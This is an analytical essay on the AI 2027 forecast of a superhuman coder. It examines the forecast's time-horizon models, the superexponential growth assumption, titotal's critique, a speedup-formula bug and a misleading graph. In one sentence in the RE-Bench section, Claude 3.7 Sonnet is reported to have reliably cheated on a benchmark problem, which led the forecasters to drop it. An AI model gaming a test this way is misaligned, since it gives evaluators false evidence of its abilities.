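Lifland's factor of 20 accounts for all the differences between METR's tasks and contractors and real engineering at an AI company. It adds 19 months to the forecast date on the exponential curve but less than 5 months on the superexponential curve, because the extra doublings come late, when each takes only about a month. Doubling the factor would move his superexponential date by about three weeks.

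Lifland seems to have relied on this when he chose the range. He wrote that he would ideally have given very long required horizons more probability than a lognormal distribution does, but that the trend would probably be quite superexponential anyway once horizons reached years. The upper end of his range therefore depends partly on the assumption of superexponential growth, and by his own account the range is too narrow at the top for anyone who doubts that assumption.

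The choice of curve also affects Lifland's forecast more than Jurkovic's. With a 4.5-month doubling time, switching from exponential to superexponential growth brings a 240-hour horizon forward by 15 months and a 20,000-hour horizon forward by 36 months. Fast exponential growth alone can produce an early date for a low threshold, but reaching Lifland's threshold before 2031 requires superexponential growth or a large research speedup.

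The group's later model is sensitive to the same assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the ratio between successive doublings could move that model's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

### Whether any horizon on these tasks means automated research

Lifland's conversion assumes that longer tasks can stand in for missing skills. An AI that is poor at vague, messy work has to manage tidy tasks 20 times as long, and then it counts as good enough. But success on well-specified tasks with automatic scoring may not translate into automated research at any particular horizon. If the missing skills don't improve along with the horizon, the AI could reach ten years on METR's scale and still be unable to do the job. (In 2026 the forecast's authors themselves came to doubt that any finite horizon would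 be enough.)

Kwa and colleagues noted that none of their tasks involves working with or against anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. The task environment mostly stays the same unless the AI changes it. One participant in the discussion under *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* said that an AI with a one-month horizon on such tasks would be like a programming savant who could barely deal with colleagues or look for missing information, spending a month on a project that someone else had fully specified and checked.

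Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. According to METR's January note, they are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, though price should roughly track the hours involved. The METR researcher who wrote the note didn't know why. A forecaster who started from a different set of tasks would have found a different trend and predicted a different year for crossing any given threshold.

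For very long tasks, it isn't even clear what the measurement would be. Most months-long projects involve other people, and METR has no tasks in which the AI goes back and forth with a person. According to the note, METR's tasks can't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project if it got a manager's usual feedback, or could do the whole job alone. Nguyen and Fithian advise reading time horizons together with plots of how task length relates to difficulty for AI, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

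One answer to the objection is that a wide enough range of tasks would still be informative. If AI outperformed people on every kind of task researchers could collect, at lengths where it should save nine-tenths of the human work, and AI research still wasn't automated, something unusual would have to be holding it back. Comparing different kinds of task would be a sensible way to identify the cause. METR's finding that AI improved at about the same pace on its messier and tidier tasks offers some support, because a constant gap can be converted into extra doublings of the time horizon, as Lifland did. But none of those tasks was as messy as METR judged real research to be, so the finding doesn't cover the work the forecast is about.

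In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff wrote in 2026 that METR's tasks are not highly precisely specified, which weakens the claim that METR measures only perfectly specified work. The staff member added that AI agents already seemed to have horizons of more than 100 hours on some software tasks that are highly precisely specified. This suggests that a horizon can change a great deal with how much of the thinking someone has done in advance.

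To estimate how much an AI with a given horizon would speed up research, METR's note says that researchers would need to record how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, for tasks of various lengths and AIs with various horizons. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. Lifland and Jurkovic had no records of this time use in April 2025, so they had to judge the required horizon by intuition. Lifland gave significantly more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps model because it estimates the missing skills one by one, while the time-horizon-extension model combines them into a single number.

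## April to June 2025: the second method and the first tests without the assumption

The benchmarks-and-gaps model, which Lifland trusted more, uses horizon growth to forecast only part of the progress toward a superhuman coder. Once AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, its time horizon still has to grow to about a month, and the model then adds some months for each missing ability.

### From RE-Bench to month-long tasks

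Lifland and Jurkovic kept five of RE-Bench's seven problems. They dropped one that an AI with many attempts can solve by luck, and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. People given eight hours per problem had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 with a setup that makes many attempts and keeps the best. The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, which is higher than about 95% of human attempts and roughly what they thought the best person would average.

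Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% interval of September 2025 to January 2031 for the saturation date, with a middle value around the end of 2026. Jurkovic's interval ended in November 2026.

Lifland guessed that an AI at this level would succeed at 60% of eight-hour tasks, which he converted to an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours. The next milestone is a horizon of about a month on software projects that have clear instructions and automatic tests and change at most 10,000 lines of code. (The simulation's range has a middle value of about 90 hours, which is closer to half a month.) Reaching this milestone takes about five doublings. The forecasters' middle value for the doubling time at this stage is three months, so the five doublings take 15 months if growth is exponential, 12 if it is superexponential and 18 if it is subexponential.

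The growth curve therefore matters much less here. Switching from exponential to superexponential growth shortens these five doublings by about three months, compared with 36 months for Lifland's sixteen doublings in the time-horizon-extension model.

The superexponential assumption still partly affects the exponential runs, through the doubling time. The forecasters lowered it from 4.5 months to three partly because a superexponential trend would have sped up by the time AI saturates RE-Bench, but they used the lower figure in every run, including the exponential ones. With 4.5 months, the exponential path takes 23 months instead of 15. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters agreed that using the lower figure in every run wasn't ideal, and added that horizon growth played a fairly small part in this model.

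### The other gaps

The table gives each forecaster's median for every step, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Step | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon growth | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same in files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
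| Parallel projects | Several projects whose code interacts | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many copies as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Whatever the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum without horizon growth | | 24.5 | 16.6 | 61.9 |

Lifland's median estimates are 18 months for horizon growth and a total of 24.5 months for the other gaps. The median of the simulated total is higher than the sum of these medians because lognormal distributions have a long upper tail. FutureSearch expected the fastest horizon growth of the three, but its other gaps add up to two and a half times Lifland's. It used the same saturation date as Lifland, so its 2032 median comes mainly from those gaps.

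The forecasters had little evidence for most of these numbers. To estimate the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that removing repeated attempts and running scores would set AI back by 1 to 18 months on RE-Bench. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because much real work is even harder to check, and then took 10–50% of the result, because an AI that can do huge projects must already be able to handle poor feedback. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the three ranges. It returned roughly 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him.

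Jurkovic compared AI's success rates on METR's messier and tidier tasks. For tasks longer than an hour, AI's success rate on the tidy ones had passed its best December 2024 rate on the messy ones seven months earlier. For shorter tasks the lag was 15 months. His other estimate of the gap, from RE-Bench scores, was 12–24 months, and he expected AI to have closed around half of it by this stage. That would leave 6 to 12 months, but his median is 3 because the model takes the geometric mean of the range he gave, 0.5 to 18 months. FutureSearch put the gap at 18 months because it thought an AI without clear feedback would have to work out what dozens of people in a company want while their goals keep changing.

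No benchmark existed that could check any of these milestones. *Comments on AI 2027* also objects that there is no particular reason to accept this list of gaps, which leaves out the ability to come up with new ideas. One reply was that superhuman coding doesn't seem to need that ability much. That reply fits the milestone's definition, which leaves the choice of experiments to people.

Estimating the gaps one by one lets readers dispute each estimate, but the estimates are no better supported by measurement than Lifland's single factor of 20.

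### The fitted curve that the simulation ignored

Lifland and Jurkovic had also fitted a logistic curve to the best RE-Bench scores over time. They assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0, which led the curve to reach 1.5 in 2026. In June 2025, the physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that the simulation never uses this curve and instead draws the saturation date from intervals the forecasters chose themselves. Lifland's interval is more than five years wide, while the interval from the fitted curve was about a year wide.

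When titotal used a program to fit the ceiling as well, the result was close to the scores AI had already reached, which would mean that AI never saturates the benchmark. Lifland and Kokotajlo objected that this made no sense, since METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. They are right that a ceiling near 0.6 is wrong, but the data can't establish whether the correct ceiling is 1.4 or 2, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach 1.5.

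The forecasters defended their own intervals in the *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They thought it reasonable to adjust a fitted trend by judgement, and Lifland believed this fit expressed too little uncertainty. They noted that the write-up had listed a different interval for each forecaster, which couldn't happen if all the intervals came from the same fit, and they added a sentence to make this clearer. But they said they "basically agree" with titotal that the RE-Bench step had no point, and they blamed a lack of time.

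The step also makes the horizon grow unevenly. With Lifland's middle values, the 80% horizon doubles about every six months, from 15 minutes in March 2025 to about 2.7 hours at the end of 2026, and then abruptly starts to double every three months. The forecasters answered that the 15 minutes and the 2.7 hours are on different scales. The benchmarks-and-gaps model measures tasks by how long top experts take, and on METR's scale the same AI's horizon would be perhaps five times as long. With that correction, the horizon doubles in a little under four months before saturation, so most of the abrupt change disappears.

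### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

Other readers ran the published code of the time-horizon-extension model with different inputs. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. Peter Johnson, whose comments led to Lifland's May revision, looked at only the superexponential runs and found that starting horizons of 15 milliseconds and four hours gave almost the same dates.

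This happens because the superexponential curve reaches every horizon within 45 months, wherever it starts. From 15 nanoseconds, Lifland's ten-year horizon is 52 doublings away instead of 16. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the extra 36 doublings take more than 13 years if growth is exponential. They add less than eight months if it is superexponential, because they come at the end of the curve, where doublings take days or weeks.

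Lifland at first defended the model, saying that medians of 2027 and 2035 are very different results and that dates cluster before 2029 because he expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow around then. Then he changed his mind. Even for an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon, the model still gave a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within about a year, and he accepted that this was probably wrong. He said he had, in effect, tied the superexponential settings to AI's horizon in 2025.

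The later reply to titotal turns this into a rule for anyone who changes the starting horizon. Its premise is that the difficulty of a doubling depends on the horizon AI has reached, and not on the calendar date. If going from 15 to 30 minutes takes 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then going from 7.5 to 15 minutes must have taken 5 months, and the doubling before that 5.6. A start that is *k* doublings lower therefore needs a first doubling time of *T*/*d<sup>k</sup>*, and the extra time before the curve reaches 15 minutes is

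$$\frac{T}{d}+\frac{T}{d^2}+\dots+\frac{T}{d^k}=\frac{T\,(d^{-k}-1)}{1-d}$$

With a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, *k* is 35.8, the first doubling takes 16 years, and the curve shifts right by 159 years.

This answers the nanosecond test well, because that test changed one input without changing another that should have changed with it. But it doesn't cover an ordinary measurement error. If METR's method measures every AI model's horizon at half its true length, the measured doubling time is still correct and only the starting horizon needs to change. Raising the starting horizon to 30 minutes brings Lifland's superexponential date forward by less than a month, so METR's measurements affect the date in the superexponential runs almost entirely through the doubling time.

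### The May revision

Lifland revised both models in May 2025, and the changes appeared on the website in June. The median of the time-horizon-extension model moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the upper end of its 80% interval from 2039 to 2052. The median of the benchmarks-and-gaps model moved from December 2028 to March 2030. Lifland and Jurkovic's page gives the effect of each change on the two medians, in months:

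| Change | Time-horizon-extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth may start later | +5 | −1 |
| A range for the share of progress that comes from software | +3 | +2 |
| Raising that share from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| A range for *d* | +1 | +1 |
| New forecast of research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of computing power | 0 | +2 |
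| All changes together | +18 | +15 |

(The rows don't add up exactly. Lifland ran 5,000 simulations for each, which leaves an error of a month or two.)

The largest change concerns how AI speeds up research. The April model multiplied progress on algorithms by the speedup from AI. The revised model calculates the combined research effort from people, AI and computing power, and assumes that each doubling of the total effort so far yields the same amount of progress. If a field has put in 100 units of effort and adds 50 a year, the next doubling takes two years. If AI triples the yearly effort to 150 units, that doubling takes only eight months, but the one after it needs 200 more units and takes 16 months, and the next takes 32. Progress therefore slows again after a one-time increase in yearly effort, and stays fast only if AI keeps raising that effort.

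Lifland also changed when superexponential growth can begin. In April, 45% of his runs were superexponential from the start. In the revised model only 25% are, and the chance that superexponential growth has begun rises as the horizon gets longer, because he thinks the argument for it is stronger there. By titotal's reading of the code, about 90% of runs become superexponential eventually. The starting point makes a large difference to a single run. These are the times to Lifland's ten-year horizon with a first doubling of 4.5 months, *d* = 0.9 and no research speedup:

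| Superexponential growth begins at | Months to a 10-year horizon | Date, from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 | April 2028 |
| 8 hours | 54 | September 2029 |
| 1 month | 65 | August 2030 |
| Never | 73 | April 2031 |

If superexponential growth starts only once the horizon is a month long, it shortens the timeline by only eight months. This explains how Lifland could double the share of runs that eventually become superexponential and still get a later median. The change hardly affects the benchmarks-and-gaps model because its horizon calculation starts from a few hours, where the new chance of superexponential growth is already higher. The schedule begins at the current horizon by default, so anyone who wants to test a much lower starting horizon has to extend it by hand.

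The revision left one error in place, in the formula that raises the research speedup from 1.1 to Lifland's 8.5. He meant to interpolate the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the whole number. Halfway along, the two methods give

$$1+\sqrt{0.1\times 7.5}=1.87\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{1.1\times 8.5}=3.06$$

so the code gave AI far too much credit in the middle years. Correcting this moves the median by about nine months. Together with the May changes, it takes the time-horizon-extension model's median from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 falls from about 55% to 30%. Most of that delay comes from the two changes to how the model treats AI-assisted research. METR's measurements had no part in it, and the new treatment of superexponential growth had a small one.

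### Taking out each source of acceleration

In *The practical value of flawed models*, a writer on AI governance describes having already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious, but gives no resulting date. Lifland published his own comparisons alongside the May revision. For each model, he charted the forecast with and without inherent superexponential growth, with and without the research speedup, and with neither. He also compared runs that are superexponential from the start with runs that never are. He says inherent superexponential growth matters much more in the time-horizon-extension model than in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, while the research speedup is important in both.

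Lifland's April inputs allow a rough version of the same comparison. Let *x* be the fraction of the required progress that AI has made so far, and *m*(*x*) the research speedup at that point. Only half of progress speeds up, so the overall pace is (1 + *m*)/2, and

$$\frac{\text{time with speedup}}{\text{time without}}=\int_0^1\frac{2}{1+m(x)}\,dx$$

This comes to 0.52 with the formula in the April code and 0.65 with the one Lifland intended. Using the middle value of every other input, including the adjustments for cost, speed and internal models, the dates are:

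| Growth | No research speedup | Speedup as coded in April | Speedup as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | July 2031 | June 2028 | April 2029 |
| Superexponential from the start | July 2028 | November 2026 | April 2027 |

These are single runs, and they leave out the slowdown the model assumes from about 2029. Including it would make the 2031 date later. But the runs agree well with the published results. Lifland's April median of August 2027 falls between the two dates in the middle column, and correcting the formula delays those dates by 5 and 10 months and the full simulation's median by 9 months.

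Superexponential growth alone moves the date 36 months earlier than July 2031. The speedup alone moves it 37 months earlier as coded, or 27 as intended. So in April the two assumptions had about the same effect, roughly three years each. Their combined effect is smaller than the sum because superexponential growth leaves fewer months for the speedup to shorten.

The benchmarks-and-gaps model depends much more on the speedup. When titotal ran the April version without it, the median was about four years later. Choosing exponential or superexponential growth changes the forecast by only about three months with middle values. A reader who rejects the superexponential curve can therefore still accept most of Lifland's preferred forecast, provided they expect AI to speed up research this much. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the model the group later rebuilt puts full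 automation of coding three to five years later, in significant part because it assumes smaller speedups before that point.

In June 2025 Lifland said that the revised models gave roughly a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He added that someone who accepted his other choices but was very confident that growth is not inherently superexponential should still put the chance above 10%. An exponential run can finish that early if it draws a short doubling time and a low required horizon. For example, with a doubling time of three months, reaching a one-month horizon takes 28 months from March 2025, and the adjustments for cost, speed and internal models bring the date to October 2027, even without any research speedup. But Lifland gave these percentages while the code still contained the error in the speedup formula, so the corrected ones would be lower.

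## June 2025: other curves that fit the same measurements

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) fitted other curves to METR's measurements to examine whether the data give any reason to prefer the superexponential curve. Removing that curve from the model doesn't answer this question, because it only shows how much the forecast date depends on the curve.

titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist whose blog is largely about debunking predictions of imminent superhuman AI. titotal claims no expertise in AI, only familiarity with computational models, and this one ran to about 300 lines of code. The original plan was to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail. Then almost a million people visited the scenario's website, and a video about it got millions of views. The critique came out on 19 June 2025, after Lifland had checked a draft for factual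 errors. Most of it concerns the April version of the model, though titotal thought the May revision left the main objections standing.

### Two curves through eleven points

The forecasters' superexponential curve has three adjustable numbers: the starting horizon, the first doubling time and the reduction per doubling. titotal let a program choose all three to fit METR's 80% horizons as closely as possible, with no research speedup. The best fit was 9.5 minutes, 4.6 months and 8.4%. The horizon *t* years after spring 2025 is then

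$$H = 9.5\text{ minutes}\times\left(1-\frac{t}{4.6}\right)^{-7.9}$$

which goes to infinity after 4.6 years, in late 2029. titotal also fitted a curve of a different kind, called "quadexp", with three numbers of its own:

$$H = 9.5\text{ minutes}\times 2^{\,2.17t\,+\,0.1t^2}$$

The exponent here is the number of doublings. In 2025 the horizon doubles 2.17 times a year, or once every five and a half months. That rate rises by 0.2 each year, so by 2030 a doubling takes a little under four months. This growth is also superexponential, but the doubling time shrinks slowly and never reaches zero, so the horizon stays finite at every date.

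Putting dates into the two formulas gives these horizons:

| Date | Forecasters' kind of curve | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Spring 2022 | 11 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Spring 2023 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Spring 2024 | 2.0 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Spring 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.1 hours | 46 minutes |
| Spring 2027 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
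| Spring 2028 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| Spring 2029 | 800 years | 200 hours |
| January 2030 | Infinite since late 2029 | 960 hours (six months of work) |

Throughout the period METR's data covers, the curves differ by at most about 15%. The error bars on any single AI model's horizon are a factor of two in each direction, so eleven such measurements aren't enough to distinguish the curves. Even a year later, the curves give horizons of 46 minutes and 1.1 hours, a difference that would be hard to detect. By the beginning of 2030, one curve gives AI that can do a six-month project, while the other gives no finite horizon.

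The forecasters' values of 4.5 months and 10% were close to the 4.6 months and 8.4% that titotal's program found, although nobody had fitted the forecasters' values to the data. So METR's points don't rule out the forecast's superexponential curve, as long as the research speedup is left out, but they give no reason to choose it over a curve that behaves quite differently from 2027 onwards.

METR had responded cautiously to the same problem in March by keeping to an ordinary exponential. titotal agreed with METR and counted the forecast's parameters. A simplified superexponential curve with the speedup has six, the version with the cost adjustment and other corrections has nine, and the benchmarks-and-gaps model has about 14. Eleven data points are too few to fit that many parameters, and they put hardly any limit on what the values could be. This isn't quite overfitting, because Lifland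 and Jurkovic set most of the values by judgement and never fitted them to the data.

Lifland defended the extra numbers by pointing out that a forecaster who expects AI to speed up research, but whose model leaves this out, has to adjust the result by feel afterwards. Nobody else can inspect that adjustment. This is a good reason to write the assumption down, but doing so gives the date no more support from data than adjusting it by feel would.

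### Six stories and their dates

titotal then drew six curves and gave each a story that would justify it. The dates are when each curve reaches the horizon that Jurkovic (240 hours) or Lifland (20,000 hours) required for a superhuman coder.

| What the forecaster believes | 240 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Only growth since 2024 counts, and each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
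| The April forecast's superexponential curve is right, with the research speedup and Jurkovic's middle values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth since 2024 is the new normal and stays exponential | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth has been speeding up gently all along (quadexp) | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Recent gains run out and horizons level off at ten hours | Never | Never |

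titotal endorses none of the six and doesn't consider them equally likely. Each needs an excuse for ignoring something. The fastest curve, for instance, fits the early models badly, so its imaginary supporter dismisses them as too weak to measure. The levelling-off curve supposes that the growth so far is the first half of an S, and titotal picked its ten-hour ceiling arbitrarily.

In this table, the choice of curve affects the dates more than the choice of required horizon. Switching between the two required horizons moves a date by at most about four years. Lifland's date varies by nine years across the curves, even excluding the one that never reaches the required horizon.

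The table's highest forecast, a 240-hour horizon by mid-2026, did not come true. Its lowest ceiling, ten hours, now looks too low, because leading models can finish tasks that take people about a work week. A wide range of outcomes between the two is still possible.

titotal concluded that the AI 2027 forecasters had picked "one very narrow slice of the possibility space". This is fair to the scenario and to the superexponential runs, but less so to the simulation as a whole. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039, which covers every date in the table. What it leaves out is the last row. Even the runs labelled subexponential go on doubling for ever, only more slowly, so no run has a horizon that levels off for good.

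The forecasters did not object to the exercise. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, their full reply of December 2025, they wrote that the six curves would have been suitable for their own blog. They had conceded in June that their choice of superexponential function was "fairly arbitrary", though Lifland found quadexp less plausible than his own curve if growth is superexponential at all. His reasons were theoretical, and he agreed that the recent acceleration in METR's data was weak evidence.

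### Running the model backwards

A backcast runs a model into the past to see whether it reproduces what has already happened. Lifland and Jurkovic hadn't tried one. Their simulation measures progress in months at the 2024 pace, a unit that works as well before 2025 as after it, so titotal could run the simulation backward by setting the time step to a negative number.

The part that failed most plainly was the research speedup, because of the interpolation error in the April code. With *x* again as the share of the progress to a superhuman coder made since the simulation began, now negative in the past, the code and Lifland's values give

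$$m_{\text{coded}} = 1.1^{\,1-x}\times 8.5^{\,x}$$

This multiplies the speedup by the same factor for every equal step of progress, so going backwards divides it by that factor again and again. Lifland had meant to do this only to the part above 1:

$$m_{\text{intended}} = 1 + 0.1^{\,1-x}\times 7.5^{\,x}$$

| Share of progress made, *x* | Speedup as coded | Speedup as intended |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 1.001 |
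| −0.5 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 (start of simulation) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 1 (superhuman coder) | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The forecasters define the speedup relative to research without AI, so a value below 1 would mean that AI slows researchers down. Researchers can ignore an AI that doesn't help, yet the coded formula falls below 1 almost as soon as the simulation runs backwards. With Jurkovic's values, titotal's backcast gave about 0.6 for 2022, and titotal calculated that AI progress would have had to become 66% faster since then. In the forecast, Jurkovic estimated that AI assistants had sped up work on algorithms by 3–30%.

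The starting value of 1.1 comes from that estimate, since the geometric mean of 3% and 30% is 9.5%. titotal guessed that the forecasters thought this starting value was enough to make the model agree with the estimate. But the coded formula has a constant growth factor, so it can't produce a speedup that barely rose in the past and rises steeply in the future. Under that formula, a speedup that rose from 1 in 2022 to 1.1 in 2025 would reach only about 1.17 by the time of the superhuman coder.

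The intended formula can, because only the AI's own contribution grows by a constant factor. Lifland thought that doubling the percentage by which AI speeds up research is about equally hard at any level, so going from 10% to 20% takes as much progress as going from 100% to 200%. In June, before the forecasters had described their fix, a reader of the critique proposed a very similar one, which treats progress as a human part plus an AI part and lets only the AI part grow exponentially.

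No document from April proves what Lifland intended. The best evidence of his intent is that the original code stores the speedups with 1 already subtracted, which would be odd if he had meant to interpolate the full speedup. He accepted responsibility for a simple bug that he should have caught.

To check the intended version, the forecasters collected six people's estimates of how much past AI models had sped up research. The six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the AI Futures Project. Their combined estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.09, and the backcast from there roughly follows their estimates for earlier models. Nobody had measured the speedups, so the check shows only that the intended formula, unlike the coded version, agrees with what its authors believe about the past.

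A smaller inconsistency remained after the fix. The simulation applied the starting value of 1.1 to the 2024 pace, but the forecasters estimated that AI was already speeding up research by 3–8% during 2024, so the increase since then was less than 10%. They said their next model would avoid the problem.

### What the bug did to the horizon curves

The same bug distorted the backcasts of the time horizon. If research used to be slower, each past year contained less progress and therefore fewer doublings, so the horizon shrinks more slowly going back in time and the backcasts overstate the abilities of past AI models.

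For a rough illustration, take GPT-3, whose 80% horizon in 2020 METR put at about 2 seconds. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025 and using Lifland's middle values, the model gives approximately:

| Growth | GPT-3's horizon with the speedup as coded | With the speedup as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 13 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Exponential | 0.8 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

With the bug, the superexponential curve is more than six times too high, while the exponential one is off by a factor of two or three. titotal's graph showed the same pattern, with a poor superexponential backcast and a passable exponential one. The forecasters repeated the backcasts with Lifland's values, added typical runs from the full simulation, and came to the same overall conclusion. But their exponential backcast fitted substantially better than titotal's, and their superexponential one slightly worse.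 They suspected a problem in titotal's version caused the differences.

Fixing the bug reverses the pattern. The superexponential backcast now comes close to METR's points. The exponential one does better from 2024 onwards but badly misses the earliest three models, because its doubling time of 4.5 months is much shorter than the 7 months that held over most of the period, and so it halves the time horizon too many times as it goes back. The bug had hidden this by slowing past research. titotal objected to the short doubling time for a related reason, arguing that a forecast years ahead needs the long-run rate because the latest rate may be temporary. The forecasters were unsure which rate would last, and had lengthened their doubling time from 4.5 months to about 5.5 or 6 by early December 2025.

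The forecasters wrote that the repaired superexponential backcast's fit was "in significant part due to luck", since they had never tested it before publication, and that they would have found the bug if they had. They also thought backcasts in general should carry little weight, because METR's trend is noisy and joins three different sets of tasks. Lifland thought GPT-3's 80% horizon should count as zero.

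I would not go quite so far in discounting the test, because it revealed an error that had made the median nine months too early and that nobody had caught before publication. But a backcast can't show which curve is right, as was already clear from titotal's two near-identical fits.

When the critique appeared, Kokotajlo and Lifland first replied that it wouldn't significantly change their median. They later crossed this out and wrote that it plausibly would. All the corrections, including the May revision, delayed Lifland's time-horizon-extension median to November 2029. The forecasters called revisions of this size normal in a young field. They noted that fixing an error in some key inputs to Tom Davidson's earlier, widely used model of AI progress had moved its median the other way, from around 2040 to around 2030.

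Although a shift of 27 months is small compared with an 80% interval of 14 years, it is large for a forecast that most people know by its year.

### The graph that did not come from the model

Most people who saw a curve from AI 2027 saw a different one from those discussed so far. The scenario's website had a graph with a steep dotted line running through METR's points to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander also shared versions of the graph elsewhere, and Alexander called the line AI 2027's prediction.

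titotal spent several weeks asking the team about this graph. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood at 30 minutes when its 80% horizon was 15. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were missing, which made the fit look better. The team said their horizons were too short to mean anything, and titotal asked why GPT-3's 2 seconds should be meaningless when GPT-3.5's 8 seconds were not. One version that Alexander posted showed 50% horizons under an 80% label, which he corrected. The caption gave a reduction of 15% per doubling, while the forecast used 10%. And the published code contained nothing that could have drawn the line.

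Lifland confirmed that the line didn't come from the simulation. He had separately built a simple superexponential curve that would reach a superhuman coder at the scenario's date. He had used 15% as a crude way to allow for AI speeding up research. He then compared the curve with the simulation runs that reach the milestone in March 2027. It was at the edge of those runs, with much faster growth in 2025 than a typical one.

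Months later the team found that the line didn't match its caption either. Each doubling of the horizon should have taken 15% less time than the last, but the code applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. Counting in doublings from one second, a horizon of 8 seconds is three doublings up. Doubling that count to six gives 64 seconds, doubling it again gives a little over an hour, and doubling it once more gives more than two years of work. The code therefore applied the reduction only about three times along the whole line, instead of at each of some twenty doublings of the horizon. In June, titotal had noticed a symptom of this error, which was that the early doubling times on the graph didn't shrink by a constant percentage.

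One reader called the graph deceptive and asked why the team hadn't drawn a run of the real model that matched the scenario. Lifland answered that this had been on his list, but he ran out of time before the deadline. Kokotajlo added that it would have been annoying to do and the simple curve had seemed good enough because the error bars were so wide.

People used the graph to score the forecast, so it mattered more than a rough illustration should. Soon after the scenario came out, OpenAI released new models with longer horizons. Alexander wrote that they had landed on "the faster curve we predicted", not on METR's seven-month trend. Kokotajlo was more careful, saying that the data was consistent with the superexponential prediction but that it was "way too early to call". titotal objected that a match with this line was no evidence for or against the forecast, because the forecast hadn't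 produced the line.

In December the team apologised for the bug and for not labelling the line clearly. But they said they had described the method alongside the graph and never claimed that the line came from the timelines model, and that most people who saw the graph online didn't know such a model existed. They also argued that they had understated their case. A typical run of the model had lower horizons in 2025 than the published line, so the new AI models would have been above that run, which would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines.

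The last point is correct about timelines, but it supports the model less. Results above a forecast show that the forecast was too slow without confirming the shape of its curve. The team acknowledged that the new results were mainly evidence about the doubling time and had little to do with whether growth is superexponential.

GPT-5's result settles little, because it can support either METR's long-term trend or the faster recent one, depending on the starting date. The model was released on 7 August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The rise from 15 minutes to 26 is about 0.8 of a doubling. Counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, that gives a doubling time of 7 months, which matches the long-term trend. The simulation started its clock at publication, in April, and counting from then, the team got about 4 months, which matches the recent trend. They seem to have miscounted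 by a month, since 1 April to 7 August is 4.2 months, not 3.2, which makes the doubling time a little over 5 months.

### A derivation, a check or a tuned guess

By the summer of 2025, the argument had moved from particular errors in the forecast to what kind of forecast it was. titotal had read it as a derivation of a date from research and data. The scenario came with five research appendices and published code, and titotal thought this appearance of rigour helped it spread. titotal wrote that in physics a model needs a strong conceptual basis or a record of matching data before anyone uses it to make decisions, and that this one had neither.

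One participant in the discussion of the critique went further, arguing that the technical details were free parameters the forecasters had tuned to their intuitions. If small changes in the inputs greatly change the result, and forecasters pick the inputs that feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. This participant still gave the forecasters' intuitions some weight because they had a good record of predicting AI. But expert intuition is a different kind of evidence from a trend that holds whatever the expert thinks, and readers should know which they are getting.

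Someone who had helped with AI 2027 offered a third reading and argued that the forecast was a check on beliefs its authors already held, much like a back-of-the-envelope calculation in an essay. In this reading, the forecast was meant to show that a superhuman coder in 2027 wasn't absurd, and nobody should have expected a simple extrapolation to produce a whole view of the future.

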